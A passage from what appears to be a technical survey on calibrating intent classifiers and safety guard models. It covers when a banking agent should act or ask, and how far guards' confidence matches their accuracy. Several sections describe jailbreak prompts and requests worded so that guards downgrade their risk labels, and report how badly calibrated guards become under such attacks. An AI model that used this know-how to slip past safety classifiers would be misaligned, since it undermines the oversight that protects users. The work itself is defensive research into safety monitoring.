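The designer picks the $a$ and $b$ that give the lowest log loss on the held-out requests. Suppose a guard model gives a request a logit of 3 for "unsafe", which is a score of 0.95. If the best fit is $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, the corrected score is 0.73. A positive $a$ keeps the requests in the same order, but $b$ can move some of them across the 0.5 threshold. For example, the score of a request with a logit of 0.6 falls from 0.65 to 0.45, which changes its label from "unsafe" to "safe".

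**Isotonic regression** corrects scores with a step function that never decreases, without assuming a particular curve. The designer sorts the held-out requests by score and finds the step function that comes closest, in squared error, to the actual outcomes. Suppose three equally large groups have scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 and accuracies of 50%, 70% and 60%. The last two accuracies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both a score of 0.65. Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors than Platt scaling, but it has to estimate more values from the same data, and merging removes the distinction between the groups that scored 0.70 and 0.80. With more than two labels, designers usually fit one function per label and pick the label with the highest corrected score, which may differ from the classifier's original choice.

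Kumar and colleagues fit a smooth curve first and then average its values within bins. The curve needs far fewer labeled requests than histogram binning, and the bins make the remaining error measurable, which is hard with a curve alone. With 100 bins, the method's calibration error on a standard set of small photographs was 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

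$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The designer chooses the $T$ with the lowest log loss on held-out requests. The fee question has logits of 4, 1 and 0. Dividing them by $T = 2$ gives 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the top score from about 0.94 to 0.74 but leaves the label as "unexpected fee". A very large $T$ would push all three scores toward one third, and a $T$ close to 0 would push the top score toward 1.

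Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. It helped less on a collection of newsgroup posts, where the ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.1%. All these figures use 15 bins, so by Kumar and colleagues' argument the true remaining error may be larger.

### Why temperature scaling can't repair a downgrade

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number $T$, which never changes which logit is largest. Suppose someone words a risky request so that the logits are 4 for "low risk", 1 for "medium risk" and 0 for "high risk". The label stays "low risk" at every temperature, even at $T = 100$, where the scores are almost equal.

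A higher temperature can still help indirectly. At $T = 2$, the score of 0.74 is below a threshold of 0.90, so the agent asks instead of acting. But it also asks about every honest request with the same logits, because no value of $T$ gives them different scores. If the designer then lowers the threshold so that the agent acts as often as before, the benefit largely disappears. With only two labels it disappears completely, because temperature scaling doesn't change how the requests rank by score.

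### Contextual calibration

Language models that choose a label from a prompt may be biased toward one label regardless of the request. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few examples and asked it to label film reviews as positive or negative. Changing the order of the examples could move a smaller version's accuracy from 54% to 93%. When they replaced the review with "N/A", the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%.

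Contextual calibration measures a model's bias toward particular labels by giving it an input without content and recording the probability of each label. The designer then divides later probabilities by those values. The method needs no labeled requests. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, applied it to guard models with a single space as the input. Llama Guard, Meta's first guard model, gave the space a 75.5% probability of being safe. If it then gives a request 0.70 for "safe" and 0.30 for "unsafe", the division yields 0.70 / 0.755 ≈ 0.93 and 0.30 / 0.245 ≈ 1.22. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.43 and 0.57, so the label changes to "unsafe".

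Unlike temperature scaling, contextual calibration can undo some downgrades. It does so by making "unsafe" easier to assign for every request, so false alarms may rise too. The effect is extreme when the model is nearly certain about the empty input (a space). The guard model WildGuard gave this input a 0.995 probability of being safe, so calibration would raise a request's "unsafe" probability from 0.01 to 0.67.

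Zhao and colleagues say they were not trying to match confidence to accuracy, so better calibration is a possible side effect of their method. An input without content may also not be neutral. For example, *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes tasks where a model compares two texts and treats "N/A" in both as a match. Its method instead estimates the bias from the average scores over a batch of real, unlabeled requests. But if 95% of a bank's requests are harmless, a high average for "safe" is mostly correct, and dividing by it would introduce a new error. Liu and colleagues suspect that such uneven batches explain the method's weak results on guard models. They found no correction that fully solved the problem.

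### The winning label and the dangerous label

ECE, as Guo and colleagues define it, uses only the highest-scoring label for each request and pools the results across labels. Suppose a bank's classifier gives 1,000 requests a score of 0.95. It labels 900 of them "unexpected fee" and gets 882 right. It labels the other 100 "transfer money" and gets 68 right. In total, 950 of the 1,000 are correct, which matches the score, so the ECE is zero even though customers didn't ask for 32 of the 100 transfers.

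Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, define a stricter standard, classwise calibration. For every label $i$ and every score $q$,

$$\Pr(Y = i \mid \hat{p}_i = q) = q$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the score for label $i$, whether or not it wins. The bank's classifier fails, because its "transfer money" score of 0.95 should have been 0.68.

For downgrades, the scores of the losing labels matter most. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 requests scores of 0.90 for "low risk", 0.07 for "medium risk" and 0.03 for "high risk", and the true counts are 900, 20 and 80. The "low risk" score is perfectly calibrated, but high-risk requests are more than twice as common as their score implies. An agent that asks before acting whenever the "high risk" score exceeds 0.05 would act on all 80 without asking, whereas the calibrated score of 0.08 would have made it ask. The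 refusal rule in *BanglaVeilGuard* also depends on this kind of calibration, because it uses the "unsafe" score even when another label wins.

Temperature scaling is poorly suited to correcting every label's scores, since it treats all labels alike. Kull and colleagues used it on an image classifier, and a statistical test at the 1% level found no significant error in the winning label's scores, but the same kind of test firmly rejected classwise calibration. Their alternative, Dirichlet calibration, lets each label's corrected score depend on the scores of all the others. For 77 banking intents, that means 6,006 parameters, which is many to learn from a small set of held-out requests. Guo and colleagues tried a similarly large correction on their 110-layer network, and its ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. Kull and colleagues got better results by penalising large weights, often beating temperature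 scaling.

Even a classwise measure can hide poor calibration on one dangerous label if the designer averages over all labels. The error of 0.27 on "transfer money" affects a tenth of the requests, so it adds 0.027 to that label's own ECE but only about 0.0004 to the average over 77 labels. Kumar and colleagues let the designer weight each label by its importance. Reporting each dangerous label separately is simpler and probably clearer. Either way, the designer needs enough examples, because 68 correct labels out of 100 are consistent with a true accuracy from about 58% to 76%.

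### Confidence that a model states in words

Stated confidence is the probability or phrase that a language model writes about its own answer, such as "80% sure". Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of the answer. The two can differ because the model generates "80%" like any other text, and nothing in that process forces it to match the probability of the answer.

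A model can be well calibrated on one kind of confidence and badly calibrated on the other, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They found no calibration results in the public release documents of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a designer will usually have to measure both kinds.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence about why a model's stated confidence can differ from its accuracy. It found one direction in the models' internal activations that tracks whether an answer is right, and another that tracks the confidence the model states. The two directions were almost at right angles, so the stated confidence reflected little of the information about accuracy in the activations.

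Token confidence depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of general-knowledge and exam questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and computed the token score after different prompts. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Changing the prompt moved the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as its original size of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it reversed which of the two was better calibrated.

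The experiment used open-ended questions, so the effect could be smaller for a short list of intent labels. Still, the result is a good reason to calibrate token scores with the exact prompt the agent will use, and it may help explain why earlier comparisons of the two kinds of confidence disagree.

Stated confidence can also be too uniform to correct. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. A threshold of 0.90 would then let almost every request through. Isotonic regression could replace the usual "99%" with the true accuracy of those answers, but nearly every request would still have the same score, so the agent couldn't tell which ones to ask about.

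## How well calibrated current classifiers are

Most of the published evidence is about guard models, and far less is about classifiers that sort requests by task. On public test sets, the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy is usually about 10 to 30 percentage points. The gap can be much larger when someone has worded a request to get past the guard, or when the guard classifies an agent's actions instead of a chat message.

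### Nine guard models from 2023 and 2024

Liu and colleagues, whose results are the baseline for later work, tested nine guard models on twelve public test sets. Six of the guards labeled users' prompts, and all nine labeled chatbot replies. They measured confidence as the probability of the winning label's token, rescaled so that the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 1.

Averaged over seven sets of prompts, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On four sets of replies, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so a low average doesn't reliably predict how well calibrated a guard will be on a particular company's requests.

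Six of the nine guards were overconfident. On one large set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a score above 0.90. The worst single result was Llama Guard's ECE of 68.1% on 239 requests from HarmBench. All of these requests are harmful, so every wrong label is a miss. Llama Guard's scores on them were probably too high throughout, in which case it recognised at most 32% of the requests and gave many of its misses high scores.

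### Jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt is worded to make a language model produce something it would normally refuse. Liu and colleagues measured the ECE on jailbreak prompts produced by several attack methods.

| Guard model | ECE, average of seven prompt sets | ECE, plain HarmBench requests | ECE, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 30.3% | 59.6% |
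| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 8.8% | 46.2% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive version | 22.7% | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive version | 22.0% | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 6.3% | 34.9% |

The mean over the six guards is 21.1% in the first column of figures and 50.8% in the last. But the attacks can't explain all of that difference, because three of the guards were already very badly calibrated on plainly worded harmful requests. The attacks seem to have mattered most for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which handled the plain requests well. (The plain and jailbreak sets don't contain the same requests, so this comparison is rough.)

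WildGuard's result is puzzling. Its F1 score on the jailbreak prompts was 92.8%, where F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. This means at least 86% of all its labels were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 14 of the 34.9 points. The rest would have to be underconfidence, unless the two figures describe different sets of labels.

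For replies, by contrast, the nine guards' average ECE was similar with and without attacks, at 21.3% on ordinary replies and 20.3% on replies to jailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that attacks change the prompts much more than the replies. If so, an agent's designer might get more reliable scores by also checking what the agent is about to say or do.

### Why the corrections helped so little

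Temperature scaling barely changed these results. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all the other sets, since designers often have no labeled requests from their own users. The average ECE on prompts fell by 2.2 points at best. On replies it fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight guards and rose by 3.1 points for the ninth.

Contextual calibration, which corrects for the label a guard favours when the input is blank, lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, by up to 2.9 points. Liu and colleagues call it "impressively effective" for prompts, which seems too generous because two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts. For the Llama Guard models and WildGuard, the correction makes "unsafe" more likely, so it is almost certain to help on those two sets. Without them, Llama Guard 2's average would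 rise from 20.7% to 22.0% instead of falling. WildGuard's ECE dropped to 0.2% or less on the two harmful sets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a set where most prompts are safe.

On the jailbreak prompts, temperature scaling lowered the six-guard average from 50.8% to 49.1%, and contextual calibration lowered it to 43.9%.

### General models and guards on the same items

*Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark by Hu, compares six general-purpose models with four guard models. The general-purpose models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model had to decide whether to flag items drawn from seven safety benchmarks, about 200 from each. The items include prompts, replies, descriptions of immoral acts and statements about social groups, and roughly half are harmful.

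The general models made very different mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Yet OLMo's ECE of 12.7% was close to the lowest of the six, so choosing a model by ECE could mean picking the one that missed the most harmful items. Computing ECE separately for each kind of item reveals the problem, since OLMo's was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on benign ones.

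All six general models were overconfident, with an average token score of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. Hu then fitted one temperature per model, which cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, where 1 would mean no correction. Llama-3.1-8B improved the least. Its ECE was still about 13%, and its false alarms were as frequent as before.

Temperature scaling worked much better for Hu than for Liu and colleagues, most likely because of the data, although the classifiers also differ. Hu fitted the temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same source. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one benchmark and tested it on others. A designer with a few hundred labeled requests from the agent's own users can probably expect results closer to Hu's, as long as the requests stay similar.

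How well a model was calibrated didn't determine how much human review would help. When Hu sent the least confident half of the items to a reviewer, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo.

The error profile also depended on the arbitrary choice of answer letters. Models answered "(A)" to flag an item and "(B)" to let it pass. Swapping the letters reversed the main direction of error in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark that Hu checked, whereas rewording the instruction reversed it in only one.

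The four guard models had fewer false alarms than the average general model. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, their average ECE was about 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

### Scoring the text under each label

Most guards read a text and predict one token, the label. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which instead measures how well each label predicts the words of the text. It uses a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words around them.

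To score a request, the system hides a random 15% of its tokens, tells the model that the request is unsafe, and records how much probability the model gives to the hidden tokens. It then does the same with the label "safe". The system repeats this with three random selections of tokens per label and averages the results. If $x$ is the request, the score is based on the difference

$$s = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

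and the probability of "unsafe" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For example, $s = 2.2$ gives a probability of 0.90.

This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe requests are equally common. If only 1% of an agent's requests are unsafe, then by Bayes' rule the designer should add $\ln(0.01/0.99) \approx -4.6$ to $s$, which turns the 0.90 into about 0.08. The same issue affects Hu's fitted temperatures, because half of those items are harmful. A score that is calibrated on a balanced test set can be far off on real traffic, even if the safe requests and the unsafe requests each look the same as in the test.

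Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven test sets, and LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%. Llama Guard 3 had 9.5%, WildGuard 10.9% and the largest Qwen3Guard 13.8%. LLaDA-Guard's lead is small, and it was the best on only one of the seven sets. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, is 8.0% in Lek and colleagues' paper and 19.8% in Liu and colleagues'. This gap is larger than most of the differences between guards, and it could come from different prompt templates, versions of the data or ways of binning.

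Lek and colleagues also measured the share of test items that a guard labeled wrongly with confidence above 90%, counting both false alarms and misses. LLaDA-Guard had few such errors, while Qwen3Guard had substantially more. Log loss also penalises confident errors heavily. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same average ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their average log losses are 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4's log loss is worse than the 0.69 a guard would get by giving every item a score of 0.5.

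### Why a strong classifier can have unreliable scores

Qwen3Guard was the best guard in the comparison at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, but good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. Lek and colleagues ran it in "strict" mode, which may have increased its false alarms.

Their explanation is that training a guard to predict a single label rewards shortcuts. A guard can do well in training by reacting to a few suspicious words and ignoring the rest of the text. To look for such shortcuts, they revealed test prompts from left to right in steps of 10% and computed the score after each step. The scores of ordinary guards often jumped from low to nearly certain when one fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually.

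In another test, they attached the same safe reply to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and had each guard classify only the reply. The share of replies labeled "unsafe" was higher after the unsafe prompt, by 42 points for Qwen3Guard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Liu and colleagues had seen the same problem in older guards. When the reply was blank, Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma predict a label in the usual way but use separate templates for prompts and replies, and their labels hardly changed, so generative scoring isn't the only remedy.

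It's unclear how much of LLaDA-Guard's better calibration comes from its generative scoring. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the label directly, it classified less accurately, but they compared accuracy and ranking, not calibration. Averaging over several random selections of hidden tokens also improved the ECE, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation.

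Scores can be even less useful when a guard writes out its reasoning before the label. *ResponseGuard*, a guard for images and text, outputs only a label. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), its ECE was 4.3%, and scaling by a single temperature reduced that to 1.5%. A guard that reasoned first put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. The reasoning has presumably settled the answer before the model reaches the label, so the label token's probability no longer reflects any earlier doubt. When the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

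### Estimating the chance of an unsafe reply

Huang and colleagues built ProbGuard to forecast whether a reply will be unsafe, rather than to label a finished text. The same first few words can lead to a refusal in one run and to harmful instructions in another, so a yes-or-no label would not show how likely an unsafe reply is.

As the protected model begins its reply, ProbGuard receives the 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities at each step. It averages each step's token embeddings, weighted by probability, and passes the results to a language model that outputs a risk between 0 and 1. ProbGuard was trained to predict the share of 16 sampled replies that a judge model labeled unsafe.

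After ten steps, ProbGuard's ECE ranged from 0.7% to 9.9% over nine combinations of protected model and prompt set, and was the lowest in eight. Llama Guard 3's ranged from 23% to 42%. The comparison favours ProbGuard because developers trained guards like Llama Guard 3 to label existing text, not to forecast the rest of a reply. The same judge supplied the targets for training and testing. The judge agreed with human labels 94% of the time on one set, but if it consistently misjudged some kind of reply, ProbGuard could learn the mistake without any effect on its ECE.

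ProbGuard also stopped most attacks early. Without it, jailbreak prompts got unsafe replies from Qwen3-8B in 54% of cases on one set of requests and 38% on another. With it, the rate was at most 1% for each of the six types of attack. Huang and colleagues don't report how many harmless replies the same threshold would have stopped.

For an agent, this kind of estimate can't replace an intent label. If a customer asks for something fraudulent and the model reliably refuses, ProbGuard should report a low risk, even though a bank may want to know about the attempt. Huang and colleagues tested text replies, so it is unclear whether the first ten tokens would also predict a harmful tool call.

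### Stated confidence in classification

Some commercial models don't give users token probabilities, so designers have to rely on stated confidence or repeated sampling. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared these methods on film reviews, product searches and question topics.

On one set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. With so few values, a designer has few thresholds for deciding which reviews to defer. One threshold deferred 23.6% of the reviews and left 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% required the next threshold, which deferred 39.7%.

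Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced this problem by using the probabilities the model assigns to digits. A model about to write "95" may also give some probability to "85" or "93". Their method uses these probabilities to compute the expected value of the tens digit and of the units digit, then adds the two. It produced at least 630 different values on each dataset, and the designer could reach 98% accuracy by deferring 28.1% of the reviews. The method works only when token probabilities are available.

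Averaged over four datasets, the ECE was 23.5% for stated confidence and 28.3% for token scores. Random scores had a lower ECE than both, at 22.3%, although they couldn't separate right labels from wrong ones. The model's own scores were probably so often near the maximum that random scores were closer to its accuracy. The digit method had an ECE of 23.4%, almost the same as stated confidence.

Hu's results on safety labels are similar. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token scores for all six general models, with 4.0% against 12.7% for OLMo. But token scores were better at ranking errors for all six, so they would be more useful for deciding which items a person should review. Merdjanovska and colleagues' results on ranking were mixed.

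### From safety labels to agent requests

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on agents. They tested guards on three datasets that differ from the usual prompts and replies. One contains records of agents' actions, and the other two require the guard to apply a written policy. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one dataset.

To improve on this, they took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote each one as a conversation, as a record of one agent's actions, and as a record of several agents working together. They then trained a small version of Qwen3Guard on all the forms of each case. Training penalizes the guard when its confidence on one form differs from the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. For example, a guard that is 0.95 confident on one form but gives the correct label an average probability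 of only 0.60 on the others receives a penalty. The penalty is larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence.

The average ECE on the three unfamiliar sets fell by 35 points. The original guard's average must therefore have been at least 35%, although Lek and colleagues measured 16.6% for a guard of the same family and size on ordinary prompts and replies. On the familiar kinds of test, the new training changed the ECE by only 0.04 points on average. Good or bad results on chat messages would have given a designer little warning about agent records. (In the paraphrase training of Pinneri and Louizos, the ECE of Llama Guard models fell by 35% to 40% on one set of replies.)

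There is much less evidence on task intents, such as "unexpected fee". Ganesh and colleagues, for example, gave only approximate scores on one dataset. Applying the results for safety labels to an agent's task labels is therefore an inference. Overconfidence is common enough across guards, general models and topics that a bank should expect some of it in its own classifier. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is harder to predict. With two labels, the winning score can't be lower than 0.5, but with 77 overlapping intents a classifier can spread its probability over several plausible labels, so the highest score may be only 0.4.

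## Choosing when to act and when to ask

Even with a somewhat overconfident classifier, a bank has to decide how high a score must be before the agent acts without asking. If the scores were true probabilities, the bank could set that threshold just by weighing the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of a question.

### The cost rule

Suppose a question costs the customer 1 unit of time and annoyance, and acting on a wrong label costs 50. If the label is right with probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $50(1-p)$, because a correct action costs nothing. Asking costs 1 either way. The agent should therefore act only if

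$$50(1-p) < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.98$$

In general, the threshold is 1 − a/w, where a is the penalty for asking and w is the penalty for a wrong action. If the penalty for showing the wrong balance is only 4 times the penalty for asking, the agent can show a balance at any probability above 0.75. An agent that both shows balances and sends money therefore needs at least two thresholds.

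Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. With a threshold of 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The scores only have to fall on the correct side of the threshold. That is hard with a threshold of 0.98, because many guard models put most of their scores above 0.90.

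An agent may also be able to do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program from the 1990s that read a user's email and estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on $p$ and the losses involved, LookOut waited, asked the user or drafted an appointment. If failing to help has a loss of 10, doing nothing has an expected loss of $10p$, so asking is better than waiting when $p$ is above 0.1, and acting is better than asking when $p$ is above 0.98.

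Horvitz also recommended that a program do less when its confidence is low. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user's whole week. A bank's agent could similarly fill in a transfer form without sending it. A wrong form might carry a loss of 3 instead of 50, which would lower the threshold to about 0.67.

All this assumes that the customer's answer always gives the agent the right label. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers leaves the agent with the wrong label, asking costs $1 + 50\varepsilon$, and the threshold drops to $0.98 - \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.93, so the agent should act on the fee question's 0.94 instead of asking. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that remember their users' preferences, proves a version of this result for two labels, but cautions that the proof doesn't show how accurate real answers are.

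### When the score isn't a probability

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 requests a score of 0.99 but is right about only 90% of them. The scores imply 10 mistakes, which would cost 500, while asking 1,000 questions would cost 1,000. Under the cost rule, the agent therefore acts without asking. It makes 100 mistakes, which cost 5,000.

Underconfidence usually does less harm than overconfidence. If the scores were 0.95 and the classifier was right 99.5% of the time, the agent would incur a loss of 1,000 from asking questions to avoid five mistakes with a total loss of 250. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors and proposed using several thresholds tied to the classes.

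A designer can correct such scores first, or leave them alone and set the threshold from labeled requests.

### Coverage and selective error

The threshold determines both coverage $C$, the share of requests the agent acts on, and selective error $R$, the error rate among those requests. Plotting $R$ against $C$ as the threshold falls gives the risk-coverage curve. For example, if a classifier labels ten requests, ranked from highest to lowest score, and the sixth, ninth and tenth labels are wrong, selective error is zero at 50% coverage, 17% at 60%, 12.5% at 80% and 30% when the agent acts on every request. The area under the curve is the average error rate over all ten steps, about 0.10 here. A lower area means that the mistakes tend to have lower scores.

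*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to pick a point on the curve. The designer can set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. A bank with enough staff to handle a fifth of its requests might prefer the second and require 80% coverage.

An error target has to fit the costs. With a question costing 1 and a mistake 50, the average cost per request is

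$$(1 - C) + 50\,C R$$

Asking about everything costs 1, so the agent's actions save money only if $R$ is below 2%. A target of 5% could leave the bank worse off than an agent that always asks. Even a 2% target is looser than the cost rule, which requires a 98% chance of being right for each accepted request, not just on average.

### A gate built from sentence meaning and wording

Cheng and colleagues aim to accept as many requests as possible for a given error target. They keep the classifier's label and build a better score for deciding whether to accept it.

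The score starts from the semantic margin, the gap between the classifier's two largest logits. For a request with embedding-based logits $z$ and chosen label $\hat{y}$,

$$m_s = z_{\hat{y}} - \max_{k \ne \hat{y}} z_k$$

The fee question has logits of 4, 1 and 0, so the margin between the top two is 3. A large margin shows that the classifier strongly prefers one label, but the classifier can still miss clues in individual words. For example, the word "fee" may point to a fee inquiry even when the classifier has chosen "declined payment".

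Cheng and colleagues therefore train another classifier, a linear support vector machine, on single words, pairs of words and character sequences of three to five letters. It produces its own scores $w$ for every label. The signed lexical evidence is

$$m_\ell = w_{\hat{y}} - \max_{k \ne \hat{y}} w_k$$

where $\hat{y}$ is still the label that the sentence classifier chose. Suppose that label is "declined payment", and the word-based classifier scores it 0.2 and "unexpected fee" 0.9. The evidence is then −0.7, because the words favor a competitor. Had the word-based classifier simply reported the gap between its own top two labels, it would have counted the same preference as +0.7.

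A logistic regression called the gate combines the two numbers:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_s \tilde{m}_s + \beta_\ell \tilde{m}_\ell)}}$$

The tildes mark numbers that the gate has rescaled by their mean and standard deviation. The gate learns the three coefficients from requests that neither classifier trained on, using whether the sentence classifier's label was right as the target. The agent acts if $s$ reaches the threshold.

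Cheng and colleagues used 60% of the labeled training requests to train the two classifiers, 10% to fit the gate, 10% to list candidate thresholds and the last 20%, about 2,000 to 3,000 requests, to choose among them. They repeated this with ten random splits for each of BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64. Keeping the last part separate matters because a threshold chosen on requests already used to fit the gate would look safer than it is.

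### How many labeled requests a guarantee needs

There are up to 51 candidate thresholds, one of which accepts everything. For each, Cheng and colleagues count the accepted calibration requests, $N$, and the errors among them, $K$. They then compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the error rate $U$ at which $K$ or fewer errors would be very unlikely:

$$\Pr\{\text{Binomial}(N, U) \le K\} = \frac{\delta}{51}$$

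Here $\delta$ is the maximum accepted probability that the chosen threshold misses its target. With $\delta = 0.05$, each of the 51 bounds may fail with probability at most $0.05/51$, or about 0.00098. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is then at most 0.05, so the designer can pick whichever qualifying threshold accepts the most requests. If none qualifies, the agent asks about every request.

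This strictness has a price in data. In the best case the accepted calibration requests contain no errors. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of seeing none in $N$ requests would be $0.98^N$, so a 2% target requires

$$0.98^N \le \frac{0.05}{51}, \quad \text{or} \quad N \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/51)}{\ln 0.98} \approx 342.9$$

To show that its error rate is at most 2%, the agent needs at least 343 accepted requests with no mistakes. With 1,000 accepted requests, it can make at most 7 mistakes, or 0.7%. A target of 0.1%, which a bank might want for transfers, requires 6,925 accepted requests with no mistakes. Meeting the 2% target for each of the 77 intents in BANKING77, rather than on average, would take at least 26,411 accepted requests, about twice as many as the dataset contains.

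Angelopoulos and colleagues describe fixed-sequence testing, which needs less data when the designer has a good idea in advance of which thresholds are safest. The designer starts with a strict threshold and loosens it step by step, allowing each test the full 5% chance of error, and stops at the first threshold that fails. The procedure can approve a threshold that misses the target only if it approves the first such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The designer has to fix the order before seeing the calibration results.

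### What the extra evidence gained

The table shows coverage and selective error, averaged over the ten runs. The sentence-only gate uses four numbers from the sentence classifier, including the semantic margin. The agreement gate uses the semantic margin and whether the word-based classifier picked the same label.

| Score and target | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | HWU64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score, 5% | 86.57% / 3.09% | 99.78% / 5.01% | 78.27% / 2.12% |
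| Sentence-only gate, 5% | 87.80% / 3.22% | 99.79% / 5.00% | 79.16% / 2.32% |
| Agreement gate, 5% | 89.27% / 2.77% | 99.75% / 4.96% | 81.93% / 2.44% |
| Signed gate, 5% | 89.63% / 2.65% | 99.73% / 4.94% | 84.30% / 2.73% |
| Sentence-only gate, 2% | 62.0% / 1.00% | 90.9% / 1.77% | 34.8% / 0.54% |
| Signed gate, 2% | 72.8% / 0.96% | 92.9% / 1.76% | 62.9% / 0.83% |

At the 5% target, the signed gate accepts a larger share of requests than the sentence-only gate, by 1.83 percentage points on BANKING77 and 5.14 points on HWU64. Most of the BANKING77 gain comes from checking whether the two classifiers agree. Using the strength of the disagreement as well adds 0.36 points on BANKING77, which may be chance, and 2.37 points on HWU64.

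The largest gain in the table, 28 points on HWU64 at the 2% target, depends heavily on the statistical method. In three of the ten runs, no threshold qualified for the sentence-only gate, so it asked about every request. With fixed-sequence testing, the sentence-only gate's coverage rises to 61.25%, against 69.15% for the signed gate, and the advantage shrinks to 8 points. A designer with few labeled requests might gain more from changing the statistical test than from adding the word-based classifier.

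If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a question, the signed gate's 5% rule on BANKING77 gives a loss of about 1.29 per request, which is worse than always asking. The 2% target reduces the loss to about 0.62, even though the agent acts less often.

One group of requests was also riskier than the average. At the 5% target, the signed gate accepted some BANKING77 requests even though their wording favored another label. These requests made up only 2.49% of all requests, but 14.33% of them had the wrong label.

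### When new requests differ from the calibration requests

Results on CLINC150 cast doubt on the assumption that calibration requests and future requests come from the same source, even without altered requests. Without any threshold, the sentence classifier mislabeled 3.32% of the calibration requests and 5.12% of the official test requests. The signed gate's error exceeded the 5% target in eight of the ten runs, although the failure budget was 5%. The runs share one test set, so the eight failures aren't independent. When Cheng and colleagues calibrated on half of the test set and measured error on the other half, the mean error fell to 2.98%. That is consistent with a mismatch between the two sources, but the number of calibration requests also changed.

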